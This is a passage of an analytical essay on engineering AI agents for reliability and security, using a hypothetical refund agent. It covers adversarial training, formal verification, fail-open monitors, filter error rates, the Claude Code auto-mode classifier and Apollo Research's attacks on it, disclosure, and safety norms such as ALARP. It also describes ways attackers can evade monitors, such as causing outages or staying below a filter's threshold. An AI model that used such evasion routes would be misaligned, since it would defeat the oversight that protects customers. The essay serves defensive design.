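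If adversarial training defeats 99 of the 100 tricks that developers know, the average success rate of attacks falls a great deal, but an attacker who knows the remaining trick succeeds as often as before. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) still recommend adversarial training in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, and it does make attacks harder. But it is a weak basis for claiming that a system is robust, since adaptive attackers beat all three of the training-based defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

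Developers can get some evidence of how a model will handle new attacks by leaving one kind of attack out of training and then testing the model on it. They might train the refund agent on instructions hidden in tiny print, then test it on instructions written in another language. If it resists these too, it has probably learned something more general than how to resist the attacks it was trained on. Anthropic and OpenAI report falling attack success rates for successive models, which suggests that some of this learning carries over, though other changes may have contributed. Nobody can test a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so it remains uncertain how well the training covers future attacks.

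### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification proves a statement about all inputs of a stated kind, whereas a test runs a program on only some inputs. An engineer first writes the property in mathematical form, for example "this program never writes outside its own memory". A person or an AI system then writes a proof, and a program called a proof checker examines every step. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that writing these proofs is an ideal job for language models. It does not matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small and itself verified, so people need to trust much less code.

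Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much labour. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and is 200,000 lines long, while the program itself has 8,700 lines.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source software libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team automatically converted these tests into formal statements, which Claude then proved. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, 900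 times as many as for seL4. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer.

A proof for every input up to 64 megabytes covers far more cases than testing ever could, since the number of such inputs has over 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees apply only to 239 particular starting points in the libraries, to inputs within the size limit, and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. If a real computer differs from that model, the guarantee may fail. The comparison with seL4 also needs care, because the seL4 proof shows that the program does what its specification says, while most of the new proofs show only that programs do not crash, and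 a library that never crashes can still make errors such as reading 3 April as 4 March.

Neither proofs about the surrounding code nor full test coverage of it can establish what a language model will do, because the model's behaviour depends on its weights. A proof that the model decides refunds correctly would need a mathematical definition of a deserved refund, which nobody has.

A proof can nevertheless limit what the model is able to cause. Let $y$ be any text the model could produce. The shop could try to prove that, for every $y$,

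$$\text{payment}(y) \le 100 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{recipient}(y) = \text{the card used for the order}.$$

This statement concerns only the payment tool, which is ordinary code. It holds whether the model works correctly, makes an error or is under an attacker's control, so it covers both risks. The shop would still have to make sure that there is no other route to its bank account and that the order database lists the right card. The proof would also not cover harm within the limits, such as refusing a refund that the customer deserves.

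### The measures compared

| Measure | Against errors | Against attacks | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting among agents with one model | Small gain, because they fail together | Very little, since one input may fool them all | Several times the computing cost |
| Voting among different models | Protects against the worst model, but may not beat the best | Some extra work for the attacker | The voter can fail too |
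| Stopping when two components disagree | Catches mistakes that only one makes | Catches attacks that fool only one | Needs a safe way to stop |
| Separate checking program | Large gain if its misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes | One input that passes both cancels the gain | False alarms |
| Safety lead and safety document in a team | Restored most of the checking lost in teams of Claude models | Not tested | One more role to design and test |
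| Least privilege | Rules out mistakes beyond the permissions | Rules out the same actions for attackers | Unusual requests go to staff |
| Confirmation by a person | Catches many serious mistakes | Weaker, since the attacker can try to fool the person | Staff time and delay |
| Rollback | Reduces the loss if somebody notices in time | Same, if the attacker cannot reach the copies | No help once data has leaked |
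| Simple override | Caps the loss from one action | Same cap, but attackers can repeat small actions | Covers only rules that simple code can check |
| Separating instructions from data | Little effect | Strong for actions, none for false content | Some tasks become impossible |
| Training on known cases | Good for common, repeatable mistakes | Good for known attacks, uncertain for new ones | Full retesting after each change |
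| Formal verification | Rules out the stated fault in the verified code | Rules out attacks that depend on that fault | Covers only the property stated, and not the model's judgement |

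## Where reducing one risk raises another

Some protections reduce the risk of attacks but raise the risk of errors, or the reverse. A stricter payment check stops more thieves but also blocks more honest customers, and a repair rushed out to beat attackers may break the system it was meant to protect. Some of these conflicts follow from logic or statistics, so spending more won't remove them unless the system's information or choices change. Others come from poor design or a shortage of staff. An assessor who mistakes poor design for an unavoidable conflict will accept a risk that could have been removed.

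### Failing open or failing closed

The designers of a protective component have to decide in advance what happens if it breaks down. A system fails open if it keeps running without the protection, and fails closed if it stops whatever the component was guarding.

Aviation regulators required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit during the cruise. Half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. According to the *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, he kept the door locked despite calls, knocks and violent blows. The aircraft hit the French Alps about ten minutes after the descent began, killing all 150 people on board.

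The door's designers planned for several failures. If its power supply failed, the door unlocked. If the pilots were unconscious, the cabin crew could enter an emergency code, and the door would unlock after 15 seconds unless somebody inside moved a switch to refuse entry. Moving the switch also disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could be repeated. Without that switch, a hijacker who forced a flight attendant to reveal the code could enter the cockpit. But the lock receives the same signals whether a hijacker or the captain uses the code, so any rule that lets the pilot inside keep out a hijacker also lets that pilot keep out the captain.

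BEA considered fingerprint readers, a key for the departing pilot to carry, and a secure area that included a toilet. It judged that such changes would weaken security, or add cost with little or no security benefit. It recommended no change to the doors because it considered attacks in flight the greater threat. The report gives no probabilities to support this ranking, and an apparently similar crash in Namibia 16 months earlier, with the captain alone in the cockpit, had already killed 33 people. Three days after the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended keeping two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. BEA expected this to make a suicide harder, though not impossible, and warned that it would also give one more person access to the controls.

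An AI agent raises the same problem when its monitor goes down. Suppose the shop's checking program is unavailable for one hour a month, and about 685 requests arrive during those 12 hours a year. If the system fails closed, 685 customers wait. If it fails open, an agent that attempts a bad action on 2 requests in 10,000 will cause an average of 0.14 exposures of customer data a year, which is more than the 0.1 a year that the shop tolerates from all errors. Attackers make failing open worse, because they can wait for an outage or try to cause one, for instance by flooding the monitor with long messages.

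Suppliers differ on what should happen when a filter cannot run. Algolia, a search company, lets content through (known as failing open) when the model behind its filter is unavailable, so that an outage does not disrupt the customer's agent. Cisco's *Fail modes*, the documentation for a security tool, recommends failing open when the inspection service returns an unusable answer. The tool also has a strict setting for customers who prefer downtime to a missed inspection. ByteChef, which makes automation software, treats a check that cannot run as a violation and has no fail-open setting. A buyer should ask which behaviour is the default, because testing a working filter won't reveal it.

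Some systems fail open without anyone having chosen that behavior. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and found fail-open handling in 30. For example, Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has an optional safety check that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the action. Two later safeguards would block the action if they received an error, but the check passes them an ordinary approval instead. Such faults are less dangerous than they sound, since only 23 of the 146 counted in the study were technically exploitable, and correcting the fault would have helped to break the attack in only one. They are still defects, though, and a developer who repairs them is not giving up a deliberate trade-off.

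A better design can set different rules for different actions. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposal for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions whenever the authorisation check fails but still allows a few emergency ones, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or calling for help. The shop could likewise let its agent accept requests and pass them to staff during an outage, while blocking all payments and emails. This would remove most of the shop's conflict, because a late refund does little harm. Separate rules would not have helped on the Germanwings flight, where opening the door and keeping it shut could each be fatal.

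### Accurate or hard to manipulate

Training a classifier to resist manipulated inputs can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some tasks no training method avoids this. In their example, the right answer $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the classifier sees one strong clue and $d$ weak ones:

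$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05 \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

The weak clues follow a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. If there are 10,000 of them and $\eta$ is 0.03, each one has the right sign only about 51% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so an accurate classifier will rely on the average. An attacker who can change every clue by up to 0.06 can't reverse the strong clue, but can move the average from 0.03 to $-0.03$ when the right answer is $+1$, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time.

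A classifier that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate on attacked ones. On ordinary inputs, the strong clue conflicts with the weak ones about 5% of the time, and the weak ones are then nearly always right. To keep its errors to 1% of all inputs, the classifier must follow the weak clues in at least four fifths of these conflicts. Under attack, the clues conflict on about 95% of inputs, and the strong clue is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these conflicts from ordinary ones, so it follows the strong clue in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all attacked inputs.

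More generally, if the strong clue is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

A classifier that used only the strong clue would score 95% with or without an attack. Giving up four percentage points of ordinary accuracy would raise accuracy under attack from at most 19% to 95%. More data cannot remove this conflict, because it comes from the task itself.

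Accuracy and resistance to attack may conflict less on real tasks than in the theorem, although early measurements did show a similar conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. In one of its fitted curves, the smallest change that fools a classifier shrinks by about 65% as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Tsipras and colleagues found that training against attacks improved ordinary accuracy when examples were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it when they were plentiful. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a review, also describes research in which such training produced large differences in accuracy between groups of data.

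Later work attributed much of the conflict to training methods. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distances between pictures of different classes in four standard collections. These distances were much larger than the changes usually made in attacks, so a classifier that is both accurate and resistant can exist for those pictures, even though existing training methods had not produced one. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues added unlabelled pictures to the training data and improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked pictures over ordinary adversarial training.

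Larger models and more data have narrowed the gap further, but slowly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Oriented Studies* (2024) that their best classifier correctly labelled about 74% of attacked pictures and about 94% of unaltered ones in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They predicted that further scaling would level off near 90% under attack. People also labelled only about 90% of attacked pictures correctly, because some of the attacks had changed what the picture appeared to show.

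Accuracy and resistance to attack conflict when the useful clues are ones an attacker can easily alter. Otherwise, much of the conflict is avoidable, because a shop can often choose its clues. A detector of forged receipts may depend on faint traces in the photograph that a forger can change. Comparing the receipt with the shop's own record of what the customer paid, which the forger can't alter, improves both accuracy and resistance.

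### Missed attacks or false alarms

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the refund agent's requests is an attack, which makes 50 a year. A filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest requests. It will miss one attack every two years and raise about 5,000 false alarms a year. The probability that a flagged request really is an attack is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0098,$$

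or about 1 in 102. To make half the alarms genuine, the filter would have to flag only about 1 honest request in 10,000.

A filter that screens requests for attacks usually gives each request a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers. As long as some honest requests score higher than some attacks, no threshold can catch every attack without flagging an honest request. A better filter can reduce both kinds of error because it separates the scores of attacks and honest requests more clearly.

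At two minutes each, the shop's staff could review all the alarms in about 170 hours a year. Staying attentive would be harder, because they would see about a hundred innocent requests for each attack. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and reviewed its actions one by one. At some point the experimenters replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the shop's reviewers did no better than the average tester, the filter and the reviewers together would stop about 7 of the 50 attacks.

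That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a reviewer who sees only flagged requests has more reason to be suspicious than someone approving routine commands. Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison, since it was promoting an automatic filter that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using people as a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions start with manual approval when the automatic filter is unavailable, so a much weaker check may replace the filter during an outage.

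The filter has two stages. A fast model, told to block when in doubt, looks at every action that reaches it. The same model then reasons more carefully about the actions it has flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
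| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Careful reasoning cut the false alarms to about a twentieth but roughly tripled the misses. Some increase was likely, because the careful stage reviews only the actions that the fast stage flagged, so it can add misses but not remove them. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from just 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

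Giving a filter better information can improve it more than moving its threshold. The safety company Apollo Research attacked an updated version of Anthropic's filter and shared the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the filter more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic had not seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for this test, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more.

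Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive. When the filter blocks an action, it gives Claude Code the reason, and the agent usually finds another way to proceed. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If every false alarm ended the session, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would end about 55% of sessions with 200 checked actions.

The rate of wrongful blocking varies greatly with what the filter is tested on. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in a test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, the same product's filter blocked 19.8% of permitted actions and missed 81% of forbidden ones. A refusal by the model itself is different from a blocked action, but it also has a downside, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5 on the exam by Kelly and colleagues.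 The shop should therefore measure wrongful blocking on its own honest requests, including those that mention fraud, medicines or a stolen card.

The right threshold also depends on what a missed attack costs. If a review costs one dollar and an attack can take at most 100 dollars, reviewing is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 100. The shop's alarms, at 1 in 102, are just below this limit. If an attack could take 5,000 dollars, the same reviews would be well worth their cost. A cap on payments therefore reduces the conflict, because the shop can let more doubtful requests through and annoy fewer customers.

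### Fast repair or renewed testing

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update to help detect a new attack technique. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, found that the computers crashed because the update used 21 input values and the installed program supplied only 20. A fault in the company's checking software had let the update pass. CrowdStrike tested new versions of its program in stages, but it sent this type of update to everyone at once to keep pace with attackers.

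The PHP emergency of October 2026 shows the pressure to fix flaws quickly. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws after researchers found them in audits with AI models. News of the flaws had leaked early, and site owners feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. The quick repairs may have prevented mass exploitation, so its absence does not show that the hurry was unnecessary.

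A simple comparison helps to decide between speed and testing. Let $h$ be the chance of an attack on any one day before the repair and $L$ the loss it would cause. Let $\Delta q$ be the amount by which another day of testing reduces the chance of a harmful update, and $D$ the damage such an update would do. Another day of testing is worthwhile if

$$\Delta q \times D > h \times L .$$

Suppose a bad update would cost the shop 10,000 dollars, an attack would cost it 50,000, and a day of testing lowers the chance of a bad update from 5% to 1%. Testing then saves 400 dollars on average. If the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, waiting a day costs 50 dollars on average, so the shop should test first. If somebody publishes a working attack and the daily chance rises to 1 in 10, waiting costs 5,000 dollars on average, so the shop should install the update at once.

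Better design can avoid much of this choice. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. If it had first sent the file to 1% of its customers and waited two hours, the crash might have affected about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. An operator can also shut off the weak function while testing the repair, as the websites did when they restricted access. If the refund agent turned out to obey a new kind of hidden instruction, the shop could turn off the agent's emails and payments until the repaired version had gone through the 15,000 tests, run in parallel. Customers would have to wait, but the shop would not have to run either a vulnerable agent or an untested one.

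The backlog of known flaws is growing largely because AI models can find weaknesses much faster than maintainers can repair them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a count by the security firm VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Somebody has to confirm each report, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else, and many maintainers are volunteers. Money for staff and automatic tests would reduce the backlog. Until then, maintainers have to choose which flaws to repair first. Since attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, there is reason to begin with those that are easy to reach and valuable to attackers.

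### Openness or secrecy about weaknesses

Publishing a weakness in an AI system warns its users but also informs attackers. Publication lets users protect themselves, buyers compare products, and other researchers check the claim, and it gives the maker a reason to act. Secrecy also protects less than it appears to, because someone else may find the same flaw. If the chance of that is 10% in any month, there is a 47% chance that it will happen within six months. AI tools that search for flaws presumably raise the monthly chance.

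The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest before a fix exists or before most users have installed it. Once an attack is published, people who lacked the skill to find it can use it the same day. Even a fix can reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. Keeping a defence secret also has some value, but not enough to make a weak defence secure, as tests by Nasr and colleagues showed.

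Researchers usually compromise by telling the maker first and publishing after a delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives makers 90 days. This works well for an ordinary program, because a programmer can remove the flaw before the deadline. It works less well for a language model that follows hidden instructions. The developer may be able to block the reported message but not its many variations, so the weakness may still be there after 90 days. In such cases, it seems sensible to give the working messages only to developers and testers, but to publish the type of weakness and how often attacks succeed so that buyers can limit what their agents may do.

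Sharing attacks privately can also produce evidence for the public. Apollo Research gave Anthropic one set of attacks to learn from and kept another for the second test, so blocking only the examples Anthropic had seen would not be enough. Because the attacks are not public, outsiders still have to trust the two companies' account of the result.

Openness is less risky for a system that depends less on secrets. A thief who learns the exact threshold of the refund agent's filter can write messages that stay just below it. But knowing that the payment tool rejects anything over 100 dollars gives the thief almost no advantage, so the shop can let outsiders examine that limit and report mistakes in it.

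## Making an "all else being equal" safety norm precise

Almost everyone would accept that, all else being equal, software should be more reliable and more secure. But this norm settles few real choices, because systems that differ in reliability or security usually also differ in other ways, such as price or what they can do. In those cases an assessor also needs a rule for trade-offs, and commonly used rules can lead to different choices.

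### What the norm compares

Philosophers call this kind of norm a *ceteris paribus* preference, from the Latin for "other things equal". The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave it a formal treatment in his book *The Logic of Preference* (1963). Under one of his principles, amplification, a preference for $p$ over $q$ must hold whether or not some unrelated fact $r$ is true:

$$p > q \iff (p \wedge r) > (q \wedge r) \ \text{ and } \ (p \wedge \neg r) > (q \wedge \neg r).$$

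The norm ranks a reliable system above an unreliable one when both are cheap or both are expensive. It does not rank an expensive reliable system against a cheap unreliable one, which is the choice most buyers face.

A stronger reading would rank every reliable system at least as high as every unreliable one, whatever else differed. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, showed that this fails as soon as someone holds two such preferences. A preference for reliability would make a reliable but insecure system at least as good as a secure but unreliable one, and a preference for security would make the reverse true, so the two systems would have to be equally good. Only three grades would remain: systems with both qualities, systems with one and systems with neither. By the same logic, a well-paid job with long hours would be exactly as good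 as a badly paid job with short hours.

Doyle and Wellman therefore compare two outcomes only if they are equivalent in every other relevant respect. If $x \equiv y$ means that $x$ and $y$ are equivalent in this sense, then

$$p \ge q \iff x \text{ is at least as good as } y \text{ whenever } x \in p \setminus q,\; y \in q \setminus p \text{ and } x \equiv y.$$

Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, built a full logic on this idea. They group possible situations that agree on a stated list of facts, and compare situations only within a group. In their example, a person prefers a raincoat to an umbrella when they have boots in both cases or in neither, but may still prefer an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without them.

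An "all else being equal" norm ranks few pairs of systems. If systems have six features, each either present or absent, there are 64 possible systems and 2,016 pairs. A norm about one feature ranks only the 32 pairs that agree on the other five, or 1 pair in 63.

### Normal circumstances and reasons that can be outweighed

People also use "all else being equal" to mean "in normal circumstances". Van Benthem and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers red wine to white, except with fish. This preference has an exception, whereas a preference with other things held equal would have to hold both with fish and without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) adds the case of poisoned red wine.

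The "normal circumstances" reading settles more choices. A shop that normally prefers the more reliable agent can choose it even if it costs a little more, since small price differences are normal. But somebody has to decide which circumstances are normal, because logic cannot determine that. The reading also works poorly for security, because attackers create abnormal circumstances on purpose.

Many people who use the phrase probably mean that reliability and security always count in a system's favour, even if something else matters more. Philosophers call such a consideration a *pro tanto* reason. The idea owes much to W. D. Ross's account of "prima facie duties" in *The Right and the Good* (1930). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* illustrates it with a person who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and passes an accident on the way. The person should stop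 and help because the victims' need outweighs the promise, even though the promise still counts.

If one agent is more reliable than another but costs twice as much, the strict all-else-equal norm does not rank them. Under the *pro tanto* reading, reliability still counts in favor of the more expensive agent, and price counts against it. This reading seems closest to what people believe, since few would say that reliability stops mattering when prices differ.

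The *pro tanto* reading applies to every choice, but it can't determine what to do until someone specifies how much weight each consideration gets. Ross thought there were no general rules for comparing the force of different duties. John Rawls objected that a theory of this kind is "but half a conception" without criteria for weighing its principles.

The weights can also depend on the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* explains that some facts cancel a reason, as coercion may cancel the reason to keep a promise. Similarly, the reliability of a program that sends fraudulent emails is no reason to use it. A reason's weight may also vary with the alternative. Resistance to hidden instructions is a good reason to choose one refund agent over a more vulnerable one, but no reason to choose it over staff who resist them equally well.

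### What has to stay equal

Anyone who applies the strict norm has to list the features that count as "else". A list that is too short leads to bad decisions, since a shop that left out price would have to pay any amount for a tiny gain in reliability. But listing too many features makes the norm pointless. Reliability matters largely because failures harm people, so a shop that held the number of harmed customers equal would have removed its main reason to prefer the more reliable agent.

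Von Wright's method holds fixed every fact that the statement of a preference leaves out, so the answer depends on how the preference is worded. Doyle and Wellman criticise him for not addressing the difficulties this causes. *What is ceteris paribus preference?* instead uses a function that picks out the relevant comparisons. Somebody still has to choose the function, but the choice is visible. A buyer can also make a preference about one feature depend on another feature, as in the conditional preference networks used in computer science. For example, the shop might prefer an agent that makes more decisions by itself if the payment tool has a cap, and one that makes fewer if it does not.

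Some features cannot be held equal because they vary together. Doyle and Wellman imagine a group in which only the short people are fat, and all of them are. If taller and thinner are each better, these preferences do not rank a short, fat person against anyone, because nobody in the group differs from that person in height alone or weight alone. One remedy is to imagine a short, trim person, who ranks below a tall, trim person and above a short, fat one.

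AI agents pose the same problem, since an agent that reads whatever customers write can also receive hidden instructions. An assessor might compare it with an agent that reads only order numbers by imagining a third agent that reads everything and is immune to such instructions. Nobody can build or test that third agent, though, so judgements about it would be guesses.

One improvement can also lead people to change something else. Under the shop's targets, the refund agent attempts 100 bad actions a year, and the checking program misses one of them every ten years. Suppose developers make the agent ten times more reliable and the shop then switches off the checking program because it seems unnecessary. The agent now attempts only 10 bad actions a year, but all 10 reach customers, so exposures of customer data become 100 times more frequent. The new agent is still better all else being equal,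 because exposures would have fallen if the shop had kept the checking program on.

The measurements depend on where the system is used. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of checking X-ray images of welds. A human inspector could examine every image for £350 each, or a model could examine them all and send the inspector only those with signs of the two more serious defects. In tests on 246 images, the model classed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound. If cracks were the only defect, using the model first would have the lower expected cost only when more than 87.2% of the welds were sound. On a site with a smaller share of sound welds, it would be better to have the inspector examine every image, even with the same model and inspector. The comparison assumes that the inspector never errs, which the paper calls unrealistic but uses as the hardest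 benchmark for the model.

A security ranking can also reverse when the attacker makes more attempts. Suppose each attempt to fool Agent C with hidden instructions has an independent 1% chance of success. Agent D is fooled by every attempt in 10% of the test scenarios and by none in the rest. With one attempt per scenario, attackers succeed in about 1% of scenarios against Agent C and 10% against Agent D. With 200 attempts per scenario, they succeed in about 87% against Agent C and still 10% against Agent D. Calling one agent "more secure" is therefore ambiguous unless the number of attempts is specified.

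### How often one system dominates another

Even when people agree on the features and how to measure them, one system may be more reliable and the other more secure, for instance because a stricter filter also blocks honest customers. The norm can rank two systems only if one dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The preference for the dominating system follows from applying the norm to one feature at a time, as long as the intermediate systems are possible or at least imaginable.

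Suppose assessors score two systems on $d$ independent features, ties never occur, and each system is equally likely to win on each feature. A given system wins on all $d$ features with probability $2^{-d}$. Either system could be the winner, so the probability that one dominates the other is

$$2 \times 2^{-d} = 2^{1-d}.$$

With $n$ systems, the same reasoning gives a probability of $n^{1-d}$ that one of them is best on every feature.

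| Features scored | One of two systems dominates | One of ten systems is best on everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | Always |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100 |
| 6 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 100,000 |

Real features are rarely independent. A careful developer may do better on most of them, which makes dominance more common. Direct conflicts between features make it rarer. For two normally distributed scores with correlation $\rho$, the probability of dominance is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$, which is two thirds when $\rho$ is 0.5 and one third when $\rho$ is $-0.5$.

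Rough scores make dominance look more common than it is. If assessors replace six exact scores with pass or fail marks, one system dominates the other in about a third of all pairs of systems whose results differ. Most of this increase comes from ties, since two systems that both pass a security test may differ greatly in how well they resist attack. A buyer who sees only a checklist may believe that one product is better in every respect when the exact scores would show a trade-off.

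### One choice under five rules

When neither system dominates, the assessor needs another rule. Suppose the shop's staff now handle all refunds, and the shop is considering replacing them with one of two agents. The flexible agent reads whatever customers write and can send a refund to a new account on request. The strict agent refunds only the original card and passes many unusual requests to staff. The strict agent makes more errors, such as refunding cards that customers have closed, but thieves find it harder to divert its refunds. The figures are invented, and the harm is what customers lose.

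| Dollars a year | Staff | Flexible agent | Strict agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from errors | 50,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Expected harm from attacks | 20,000 | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Total expected harm | 70,000 | 90,000 | 40,000 |
| Running cost | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

The flexible agent is cheaper and makes fewer errors, while the strict agent resists attack better, so neither dominates. Write $H$ for the expected yearly harm and $C$ for the yearly running cost. Five common rules give these answers:

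| Rule | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | $H_{\text{error}} \le e$ and $H_{\text{attack}} \le a$ | Depends on $e$ and $a$ |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Lowest $H$, unless the extra $C$ is grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented | Strict agent |
| At least as safe as what it replaces | $H_{\text{new}} \le H_{\text{old}}$ | Only the strict agent passes |
| Cost against expected harm | Take a precaution if its cost is below the harm it prevents | Flexible agent |
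| State of the art | $H_{\text{new}} \le H_{\text{best available}}$ | Strict agent, unless "state of the art" means common practice |

### Fixed thresholds

If the limits are $40,000 for errors and $50,000 for attacks, only the strict agent passes. If they are $20,000 and $100,000, only the flexible agent passes. If they are $20,000 and $50,000, both fail.

Thresholds work best when testers can measure the harm and somebody other than the seller has set the limit in advance. A reviewer can then check the result without putting a price on a customer's loss. But the limit may be arbitrary. One system can pass and another fail even if they are almost equally safe, and a seller gains nothing by improving a system that already passes. If both agents pass, the shop needs another rule to choose between them.

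Developers of the most capable general-purpose models often set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for how much harm they expect from it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that capability thresholds do not necessarily replace estimates of risk and can build in an unstated tolerance for risk. For example, a developer that restricts a model once it can help with a serious cyberattack has implicitly accepted the risk from models just below that level.

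### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires many organisations to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", often shortened to ALARP. The main case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. As HSE explains the judgment, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two:

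$$\frac{\text{sacrifice}}{\text{benefit of the risk reduction}} \gg 1.$$

The rule therefore favours safety, since organisations must take a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than it saves. They also cannot use a lack of money as an excuse. HSE has no formula for how large the ratio must be, but believes it should rise with the risk.

HSE applies this law to health and safety, not lost refunds, but the shop could use the same test. HSE normally compares each option with the present situation. Compared with the staff, the strict agent prevents 30,000 dollars of harm a year and costs 800,000 dollars less, so there is no sacrifice to weigh. The flexible agent is cheaper still, but HSE says the law does not let it accept a "less protected but significantly cheaper option". The shop should therefore choose the strict agent.

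The answer is less clear if the shop already uses the flexible agent. Switching would then cost 100,000 dollars a year and prevent 50,000 dollars of harm, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a ratio of 2 is grossly disproportionate. HSE accepts that an existing plant may carry more risk than a similar new one, partly because later changes can cost more. A company could exploit this by releasing a weak system and then arguing that improvements are too expensive, so an assessor should also ask whether the original choice was acceptable.

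The test works best for precautions with known costs and effects, and is harder to apply to extreme risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would seem to give an AI system infinite severity, and suggests that ALARP eases this problem. But ALARP helps only if the assessor gives the harm a finite value, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss.

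Some calculations presented as ALARP also omit the preference for safety. In the weld example, Di Francesco and colleagues choose the method with the lowest total expected cost, so a pound spent on inspection counts the same as a pound of expected damage. HSE would ask for more spending on safety than that.

### At least as safe as what it replaces

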